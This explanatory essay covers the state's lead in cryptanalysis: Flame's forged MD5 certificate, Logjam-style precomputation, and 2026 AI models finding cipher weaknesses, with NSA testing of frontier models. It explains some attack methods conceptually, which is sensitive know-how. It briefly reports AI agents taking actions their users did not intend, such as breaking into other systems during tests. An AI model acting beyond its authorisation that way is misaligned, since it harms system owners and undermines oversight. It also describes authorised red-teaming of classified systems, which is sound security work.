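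At the last AES conference, each finalist team had to say which rival cipher it would favor. The four teams competing against Rijndael all named it, provided that its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, extended it to at least 18 rounds. NIST did not change the number of rounds, partly because the critics disagreed about how many to add. It selected Rijndael in October 2000, largely because the cipher ran well on everything from smart cards to specialized hardware.

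### Approval for top secret data

NIST intended AES for sensitive but unclassified data. In June 2003, after a review by the NSA, the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the government's classified systems, approved AES for classified data too. *National Policy on the Use of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2003) allowed agencies to use AES with any key length for data up to the SECRET level, and with 192-bit or 256-bit keys for TOP SECRET.

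Unlike DES, Rijndael was designed without the NSA, yet the agency accepted it for the secrets that other countries' codebreakers would most want to read. This is strong evidence that open research had reached the standard the state needed.

If the NSA had approved AES knowing how to break it, in order to encourage foreigners to use it, it would have put American top secret traffic at risk, because any good team in Moscow or Beijing might discover the same mathematical weakness. That kind of gamble made some sense with Dual_EC, because only someone with the secret number could use the backdoor.

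But the approval shows only that AES was good enough. The NSA could still have known more than outsiders, because it could have had a method that weakened the cipher slightly and still considered it safe. The policy also required the NSA to certify every product that used AES for classified information, and it encouraged agencies to use a mix of public ciphers and the NSA's own. A sound cipher can fail in a badly built device, and the NSA evidently still trusted its own judgment of devices more than industry's.

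### The forged certificate in Flame

In May 2012 Iran's computer emergency team and two security laboratories, Kaspersky Lab and CrySyS Lab, found a spy program called Flame on computers in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. It logged keystrokes, captured Skype conversations and recorded sound through microphones. Malware experts were nearly certain that a state had built it. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed it together.

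Flame spread by posing as Windows Update. An infected computer intercepted update requests from others on the same network and sent them a fake security patch. The patch carried a valid signature, which Windows required before installing it. To produce that signature, the attackers first got a Microsoft licensing service to sign a harmless-looking certificate using the old hash function MD5. They then moved the service's signature to a different certificate that had the same MD5 hash but let them sign software. Microsoft had been replacing MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked this service.

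Flame needed a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as the start of a harmless certificate and the start of a dangerous one. The attacker then calculates a block of random-looking data to add to each, so that the hash function reaches the same internal state for both. If both messages continue identically from there, they have the same fingerprint. An ordinary collision, like the first MD5 collisions that Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues published in 2004, would not have been enough, because the two messages had to be identical except for a stretch of random-looking data.

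The attacker first uses a version of the birthday attack, trying many endings for the two beginnings until the internal states differ only in a way that is easy to remove. The attacker then cancels the remaining differences by adding pairs of specially constructed blocks. Flame used four pairs. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published the general method in 2007. Stevens and six colleagues later used it to forge the certificate of an authority that web browsers trusted.

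Investigators had only the malicious certificate, because the harmless one it collided with was lost. Stevens wrote a program that guessed how the colliding blocks of the missing certificate had differed and checked whether the guess produced a collision. It recovered the missing blocks, and their pattern of differences matched no published attack. CWI, the Dutch research center where Stevens worked, quoted him in 2012 as saying that the design "required world-class cryptanalysis".

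A later and fuller reconstruction by Fillinger and Stevens, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, gave the attackers less credit. It estimated that each attempt took at least 2⁴⁶·⁶ MD5 calculations and more probably about 2⁴⁹·³, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. The method Stevens and his colleagues published in 2009 needed about 2⁴⁴·⁵⁵, which is 4 to 27 times fewer. Fillinger and Stevens found "no indications at all of superior techniques". The attackers probably had to repeat the calculation many times, but about 560 cores could finish one attempt in three days, and a large academic group could have afforded that.

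The attackers' computers were apparently not extraordinary either. A brute-force birthday search would have taken nearly 50,000 times as many calculations as the method they used, and a team with enough computing power for that would have had little reason to design a new attack.

Flame's developers may have had a short lead over public researchers. Kaspersky traced the program back to at least 2010, and CrySyS found signs that it or a forerunner existed in 2007, so the developers could have built their attack before the public version appeared. But the attack used a variant of the patterns Wang's team had published. Unless the developers had discovered those patterns independently, they were at most about three years ahead.

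Flame may not show the best an agency could do. Network Computing quoted the cryptographer Matt Blaze in 2012 as saying he would expect intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to expose a new technique by putting it in malware. Fillinger and Stevens answer that nobody publicly knew at the time that an attack could be reconstructed from a single certificate, so Flame's developers had little reason to hold back. If the developers had worried about exposure, they could have used a better attack, for which free software had been available since mid-2009. This is a good answer, but it covers only one team, and no government has confirmed whose team it was.

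### One computation for many connections

The researchers who in 2015 discovered Logjam, an attack on leftover export-grade keys, also asked whether a state could break ordinary Diffie-Hellman key exchange with a 1,024-bit prime, which most people still considered safe. To do that, an eavesdropper has to work out which power of the base produced an intercepted number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2019), a revised version of their study, explains that the hard part of this work depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse the result against everyone who shares that prime.

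A simplified method shows why, using a base of 3 and a prime of 17. The attacker first works out a short table that gives a few small primes as powers of 3:

- 2 = 3¹⁴ mod 17
- 3 = 3¹ mod 17
- 5 = 3⁵ mod 17

Suppose the attacker then intercepts the number 15. This is 3 × 5, or 3¹ × 3⁵, so the secret is 1 + 5 = 6. The attacker can use the same table to find the next person's secret. That person sends 11, which isn't a product of the primes in the table. Multiplying it by 3 gives 33, and dividing 33 by 17 leaves a remainder of 16, or 2⁴. The table gives 2 as 3¹⁴, so 2⁴ is 3⁵⁶, which is the same as 3⁸ because the powers of 3 repeat every 16 steps. Removing the extra 3 leaves 3⁷, so this person's secret is 7.

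The best method known for large primes, the number field sieve, is much more complicated but also begins by building such a table. Adrian and colleagues tested it on the two 512-bit primes most commonly used for export-grade connections. Building the table took a week for each prime, and after that they could break a typical connection in about 70 seconds.

Programmers had reused primes because generating good ones takes a lot of computing and sharing them seemed harmless. One 1,024-bit prime, published in a 1998 standard, was built into software for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a company's internet traffic, and into SSH, which administrators use to control distant computers. The researchers estimated from internet scans in early 2015 that a table for this prime would let an eavesdropper read connections to 66 percent of VPN servers and 26 percent of SSH servers. A table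 for another prime would expose connections to 18 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites. The eavesdropper would only have to listen, whereas a Logjam attacker has to alter the traffic.

The researchers estimated that computing a table for a 1,024-bit prime would take about 6 million years on one processor core, and that breaking each connection would then take about 30 days on one core. Many cores could share the work. Special chips would be far cheaper, and a machine built from them that could finish one table a year would cost roughly $13 million, with $8 million for finding the relations between numbers and $5 million for solving the resulting equations. In 2015 the researchers had guessed hundreds of millions of dollars.

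These figures are rough. The researchers extrapolated from smaller primes with a formula that can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the $5 million figure assumes savings that engineers had estimated only for a related problem. But the NSA could have afforded even $130 million. According to a leaked budget, spending on the agency and related military codebreaking was $10.5 billion in 2012. The request for 2013 included $247 million for a program called "Cryptanalytic IT Systems", over $100 million more than before.

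### Whether the NSA built such a machine

The leaked documents show that the NSA could decrypt a great deal of VPN traffic, but they don't explain how. Der Spiegel's *Inside the NSA's War on Internet Security* (2014) accompanied the release of documents on the decryption system. When the agency collected a VPN connection of interest, it sent the opening messages, in which the two ends agree on a key, to its codebreaking division. The division used high-performance computers to try to recover the key and, if it succeeded, sent the key back.

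Adrian and colleagues argue that this fits an attack on the shared prime. Such an attack needs the opening messages from both ends and, in the older version of the protocol, a password the two ends agreed on beforehand. The NSA's instructions list both as requirements, and the agency kept a database of the passwords. The system also seemed to work on many kinds of VPN, whoever owned them, which would be hard to do by breaking into each one.

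The researchers admit that this doesn't settle the matter. The NSA also planted software in some routers to read their traffic, but that method didn't need the opening messages, so it seems to be separate. Cryptography Engineering's *On the new Snowden documents* (2014), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, points out that many VPNs used broken protocols or guessable passwords. Guessing the password isn't enough to break the protocol Adrian and colleagues studied, because the key also depends on the Diffie-Hellman secret. But the NSA may have had another way to get that secret, and no public document mentions a table for a 1,024-bit prime.

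Green's view seems to have shifted. In December 2014 he wrote that the leaked documents contained very little evidence of mathematical breaks. The next year he co-wrote the Logjam study, which found signs of a very large break in some of the same documents.

### A closed gap or a hidden one

The documents are the best evidence that the mathematical gap had nearly closed. They describe an agency that mostly relied on stealing keys and weakening commercial products rather than on breaking the mathematics. It kept databases of private keys for major websites, and in one common kind of web encryption a single private key can decrypt years of recorded traffic. It had trouble breaking several well-studied open-source programs, including PGP for email and TrueCrypt for files. Its experiments in tracing users of Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, were naive by academic standards.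 Green found only one significant piece of news about cryptanalysis in the release, a 2008 summer project on AES by a visiting undergraduate.

The student's paper also mentioned that the NSA had "in-house techniques" for attacking block ciphers, but didn't describe them. Green warned that most of the documents were for analysts and operations staff, and that many of the agency's systems seemed designed to hide its codebreaking methods from them. The agency may therefore have made great discoveries that don't appear in the documents because Edward Snowden couldn't see them.

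Officials had hinted at something larger. In 2012 the journalist James Bamford quoted an unnamed official as saying that the NSA had made "an enormous breakthrough" several years earlier. In the leaked budget for 2013, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the agencies were investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". A table for a 1,024-bit prime would fit both remarks, but so would many other advances, and officials asking for money have a reason to sound impressive.

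Schneier (2013), in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, thought it very probable that the NSA had techniques unknown to academics but doubted that these techniques could read real traffic. He estimated that nobody could search more than about 2⁸⁰ keys, so an attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key would have to reduce the work by a factor of at least 2⁴⁸. It would also have to work with very little known text, such as the standard opening of a Word document. The best attack on DES reduced the work by a factor of only 2¹⁷ and needed 70 terabytes of known text. He considered a secret advance against public-key cryptography more likely, because no theory limits how good such attacks can become.

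Schneier calculated from the leaked budget that the codebreaking program spent about $440 million a year on research and technology, probably more than everyone else in the world spent on cryptography research. The NSA could also read everything outsiders published while keeping its own work secret. With both advantages, it should know some things that outsiders don't.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the state had little or no useful lead in attacking block ciphers and hash functions. It trusted AES, a foreign academic design, with its own secrets, and Flame's collision attack, the one state-built attack that outsiders have reconstructed, was less efficient than the published method. Whether the state led in public-key cryptography is less certain. But even if the NSA did attack 1,024-bit primes, as Adrian and colleagues suspect, it would have needed only the published methods from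 which they worked out the attack. Its advantages over them were the money to build the machine and access to the cables that carried the traffic. It would still have had good reason to keep the machine secret, because VPN operators could have defeated it by switching to a 2,048-bit prime.

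## AI companies' discovery of cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

For most of the history of cryptography, people devised attacks and machines only did calculations. In 2026 AI models began to devise attacks too. The companies that trained them published some of these attacks and reported others privately to the US government, which asked them to stop looking for more.

### Published attacks on HAWK and shortened ciphers

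On 28 July, Anthropic, one of the frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both.

One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and an attacker has to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. A symmetry is a way of moving a lattice that maps it onto itself, as a quarter turn does with a square grid, and some symmetries make the rotation easier to find. Earlier researchers had proved that a suitable symmetry would allow an attack but had not shown whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice, and the model found one.

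The expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. But the designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security, and the scheme would then lose many of its advantages.

The model took about 60 hours to find a weakness in HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The advice the model received was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

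The other attack was on AES with seven rounds instead of ten. Attacks of this type store intermediate results in a large table, then look for a match. One stage of the best earlier attack had to try 256 possible values and look each one up. The model devised a fingerprint that stays the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with other savings it makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor. The attack still requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ plaintexts of the attacker's choice, 2⁵⁸ times as many as Biham and Shamir's attack on DES needed.

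The model's early runs ended with messages that AES was too hard to attack. A researcher replied with a few short, nontechnical prompts urging it to look for something worth publishing. The attack took about a week to devise, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

Each of the two attacks cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for using its models. This was less than the Electronic Frontier Foundation spent on its DES machine, and a tiny fraction of the $440 million a year that Schneier estimated for the NSA's codebreaking research. The $100,000 excludes the cost of training the model, which few organizations could afford. But a company that has such a model can look for attacks without employing many cryptanalysts, though it may need them to check the results.

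The model also attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an international standard cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts. The new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. None of these attacks affects a system in use, because NIST has not adopted HAWK and the full versions of AES and LEA remain unbroken. Anthropic nevertheless gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that mattered in practice.

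### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices that seemed more alarming, because NIST's new post-quantum standards also depend on lattices. The standards use structured lattices, whose regularity allows shorter keys. The cryptographer Steve Bellovin explains in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the papers show structured lattices are weaker than unstructured ones. But an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe" to benefit.

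Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that Anthropic showed the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. The company said that its results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, found the results somewhat reassuring. He reasons in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the AI companies were evidently attacking the new standards, and that these results were the best they had found.

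### What the government and the companies confirmed

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, that AI companies had been discussing undisclosed findings with the government in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

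On 2 December, the NSA (2026) announced in a press release that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affected some of the cryptography people now rely on. It said these findings, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat". It told the owners of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

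In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

The two texts differ in emphasis but don't strictly contradict each other. The press release was for people who need to protect secrets for decades, and it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Bellovin points out that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while hardly anyone else will care about today's messages by then. Valsorda noticed that the joint statement's wording also allows for a threat that is immediate but not widespread, for example if only a few organizations could afford the attack.

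Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the guidance that night. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a *Register* report that British officials had also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said there was "no immediate threat".

On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian points out that the research NIST mentions appears to be the published lattice papers, not the secret findings. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms.

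Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

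They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Under an executive order from June, federal agencies have until 2030 to replace the methods that protect keys in their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the move. The companies' haste suggests that they take the findings seriously, though it doesn't show how close they think a practical attack is.

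### Whether 256-bit elliptic curves are affected

None of these statements named the weakened algorithms, so outsiders tried to work out which they were. Most of them suspected algorithms that use elliptic curves of about 256 bits. Such curves include P-256, on which Dual_EC's points lay, and Curve25519, which many browsers and messaging apps use. The best published attack on such a curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly the square root of the number of points on the curve.

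Valsorda based his inference on the guidance issued with the NSA's press release. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521", which are two larger curves. This covers P-256 and the signature method based on Curve25519. The list also includes "pairing-based" methods, most of which use groups of about 256 bits, but it does not include RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would pose no significant threat without much better quantum computers, and the NSA had announced no progress on those.

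In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure what the list meant. The NSA already recommended P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA before the discoveries, so he would have expected the same choices without any new attack. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) adds that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, so an algorithm's absence from the list doesn't mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin also note that the NSA did not call any of the listed algorithms broken or weakened.

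There is some evidence besides the list. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes Schneier, who heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 "was broken", though he did not know the details. The same post reports that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites. Google was one of the companies talking to the NSA, so its browser team may know more than the public. The team may also simply have followed the NSA's guidance.

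Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA was also affected. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Those guidelines accept RSA for now, which suggests to Bellovin that AI has made no progress on factoring.

A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore the most likely explanation, but nobody with access to the findings has confirmed it on the record. Even if it is correct, a "broken" curve may still be impractical to attack. Cryptographers would call P-256 broken if an attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but 2¹⁰⁰ is still about a million times more than the 2⁸⁰ that Schneier thought anyone could manage in 2013. If an attack took only 2⁷⁰ steps, a government could probably read selected messages.

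### The pause and the proposed rules

int08h quotes a report in *The Information* on 30 November that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. They included factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, which between them underlie almost all public-key cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

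*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* story on the background to such instructions. According to the story, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

Two reports published on 6 December differ on whether all the companies paused. VandeHei wrote that the Trump administration had asked them to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them had. A Reuters story, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. They said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had paused in October.

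Reuters' account is more specific, but neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed it. The pause may not have covered everything. Anthropic published its lattice papers weeks after its pause reportedly began, though it may have finished the research earlier. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. The companies may have stopped searching for new attacks but continued to measure what new models can do.

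According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering three rules for future work:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant codebreaking result that AI helped to produce.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The agency has shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. A first look would give the NSA more control than it had under the voluntary review of 1981, when authors sent papers to the agency and a journal at the same time. Requiring clearances would be a larger change, since governments have rarely done so for theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who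 would need exemptions or would have to leave the work to Americans. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might not be allowed to see their own results.

Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. But in July, Anthropic and three universities had released CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for testing how well AI models can break them, to make such research easier for others. A designer checking a new cipher and an attacker trying to break it may ask a model for the same thing, so strict safeguards would obstruct both.

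On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that deciding "who sees what when" was rightly up to the government.

### Whether secrecy would help

The government's supporters worry about theft and independent discovery. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause reduces that risk because China cannot steal attacks the companies have not developed. The officials also have reason to doubt the companies' defenses, since the companies largely oversee their own security. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

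A pause in the United States can't stop foreign companies from making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

The timing supports them. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If so, the pause had already used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The two companies' separate discoveries also suggest that such findings don't stay exclusive for long, though the companies haven't said whether they found the same weakness. GCHQ kept its lead on the method behind RSA for over three years, while few people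 outside the agencies were working on the problem. Among several companies with similar models, one is unlikely to stay ahead for that long.

Defenders also need some of the information the government is withholding. Soghoian fears a rushed replacement of cryptography throughout the economy, without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing computers for the year 2000. Changing everything at once would cost more and could take important systems offline. An organization that knew which algorithm was weak could replace that one first.

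Knowing what the attack requires would also help. int08h distinguishes between attacks that need many signatures from one device, those that need a huge table computed in advance, and those that need only a public key. Companies could limit how often each key signs to protect themselves from an attack that needs many signatures, but this wouldn't stop one that needs only a public key.

Without such details, people reacted to rumors. The price of Bitcoin, whose signatures rely on 256-bit elliptic curves, fell sharply. Tsai quotes a report that, within hours of the warning, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, urged calm, and Soghoian quotes his view that people were reading too much into the announcements. But the lack of details made his reassurance, like the alarms, hard to check.

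Publishing details can also help attackers. Even a hint can be enough, as the unexplained correction to SHA was, and someone with a capable AI model might now need only months to follow one up. This is mainly a reason to withhold the method. The NSA's list has already led many experts to suspect 256-bit curves, so confirming or denying that suspicion would probably tell adversaries little but would let everyone else plan. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for it publicly.

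### Whether the NSA already knew

The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, which raised the question of whether the NSA had found them first. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues that the agency had. His evidence is mainly the NSA's changing advice. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those who had not yet moved to avoid spending much on the change and to prepare for post-quantum algorithms instead. It also dropped P-256 from its approved list and restored RSA to it.

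The new list required elliptic curves on which the best known attack would take 2¹⁹² steps, but it accepted RSA keys that an attacker could break in about 2¹²⁸ steps. Wang thinks the NSA wanted a larger margin for curves because it knew of an attack on the smaller ones. He also asks how the NSA could be sure, so soon after learning of a new attack, that it would not soon extend to P-384. The agency might have been sure of this if it had already studied the attack for a decade.

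The NSA gave other reasons at the time, saying that progress in quantum computing had made elliptic curves a poor long-term solution and that old RSA systems would stay in use longer than it had planned. Wang finds this unconvincing, because no quantum computer in 2015 could threaten either method. But an agency that protects some secrets for 75 years has to plan for machines that don't exist yet, and it made little sense to pay to change cryptography twice when once would do.

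Wang also points to the NSA's long resistance to hybrid methods, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum algorithm so that an attacker has to break both. He suggests the agency saw no value in the curve. In December, however, it accepted a widely used hybrid that includes Curve25519. Valsorda thinks this supports the agency's earlier explanation that it opposed hybrids to keep systems simple. The change doesn't show whether the agency considers the curve weak, since a hybrid is safe as long as its post-quantum half is sound.

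The NSA's reaction in 2026 doesn't settle whether it already knew of the attack. VandeHei wrote that the companies' progress "spooked" the agency. The NSA would be alarmed if the attack was new to it, but it would be just as alarmed if others had found an attack it had secretly used for years, and it would then have even more reason to ask for a pause.

Soghoian concludes that only people with access to classified information can answer the question. A dated internal paper would settle it, as the GCHQ reports did for public-key cryptography, but the agency is unlikely to release one soon. Anything outsiders can observe, such as a recommendation or a request for secrecy, could have an innocent explanation.

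If Wang is right, the NSA had a lead of at least 11 years, and the gap narrowed less after 2000 than it seemed to. The agency also left ordinary users exposed while steering its own customers toward larger curves. If he is wrong, AI companies found a serious weakness in widely used cryptography before the NSA did, and the agency learned of it because they chose to report it. The second possibility requires fewer assumptions, because Wang's case depends on a hidden motive behind advice that the NSA explained in public. Still, the agency's conduct over Dual_EC is a good reason not to dismiss him.

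### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The US government makes such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it for review and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Officials from several departments consider how widely people use the affected product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, how much harm adversaries could do with it, and how valuable it is for intelligence. If the officials can't agree, they vote. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it is one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret. Soghoian describes the process as built to weigh secrecy against safety, but biased toward secrecy.

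If the NSA did know about a weakness in elliptic curves, the weakness should have gone through this process, but decisions on particular flaws are normally secret. Neither the NSA's announcement nor the companies' statement mentions the process, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone used it in 2026.

The process was designed mainly for flaws in products, which the government can quietly report to the manufacturer to repair. No single manufacturer can repair a mathematical weakness in a standard. The only repair may be for everyone to change algorithms, which takes years and can't be done quietly. The charter allows agreements with outside partners to restrict what the government discloses. In this case the partners already had the findings and could have published them, so the government needed their cooperation to keep the details secret.

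AI also changes how likely others are to rediscover a flaw, which officials have to weigh. Wang expects a Chinese model to reach the same result within months to a year. This is a guess, but if he is roughly right, keeping such a flaw secret would give the codebreakers only a short advantage, and each month of secrecy would leave defenders less time to replace what the flaw affects.

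## The NSA as a tester of frontier AI models

When the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research, the NSA already had a formal role in testing their models. Under an executive order of June 2026, the agency's director decides which unreleased models are good enough at hacking to need special government attention. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency has the expertise for this, because the tests are classified and the government won't release the rules.

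### From a security center to a testing role

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced an AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. He warned that the American lead in AI "should not be taken for granted", according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the center would combine the agency's separate AI security projects and develop ways of evaluating AI systems. It would serve the military, the intelligence agencies and defense companies. The article does not mention the center having a say over models that companies planned to sell to the public.

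In 2026 the federal government began to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. The NSA's center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines its subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The page also claims decades of expertise and calls the agency a leader in the field, but offers no results that an outsider could check.

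The center does publish advice. In October, NSA (2026) announced ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend, such as breaking into other systems during a test. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a NIST center helped write them.

It is unclear who inside the NSA now tests models. In September General Joshua Rudd, the current director, began reorganizing the agency into five "mission centers", one for AI. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that nobody had yet decided what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the Super Intelligence Security Center.

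### What the June order gives the testers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials.

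The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

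In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The government may therefore see a model well before the public does. Thirty days is still short for difficult work. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a single attack on shortened AES.

The order doesn't define "access". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* lists several possibilities: the NSA could use a model through the company's own service, install a copy on government computers or receive access only for testing classified networks. Testers using a company's service can't safely give the model secret material.

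The order doesn't let the testers require anything, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can decline to take part, and the order doesn't specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds. In August the White House told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

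The threshold covers only hacking ability, and the test comes before release. Tech Policy Press published an argument that any such threshold should be only a first screen. The government would also need tests of other dangerous abilities, incident reports, and a way to detect later changes, since further training can change what a model can do.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before their release since 2024, and in May 2026 many of the other leading developers agreed to similar tests, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The order does not name CAISI and says only that the other agencies should consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. CAISI therefore has less authority over the hacking threshold than the NSA, even though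 it had been testing models for two years when the NSA started.

In practice the two overlap, and the companies reported their cryptographic findings to both. The NIST center that joined the October guidance, the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", appears to be CAISI under a new name. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the spy agencies to lack early access, but that the Commerce Department should have a role too, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

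### What Mythos found in classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said of the NSA's tests at a hearing on 11 June that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Rudd.

In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an anonymous official gave a more modest account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. A flaw may lie behind other defenses or take weeks to exploit. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an official told *The Economist*'s defense editor that Warner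 had misunderstood Rudd. By this account, the work was red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

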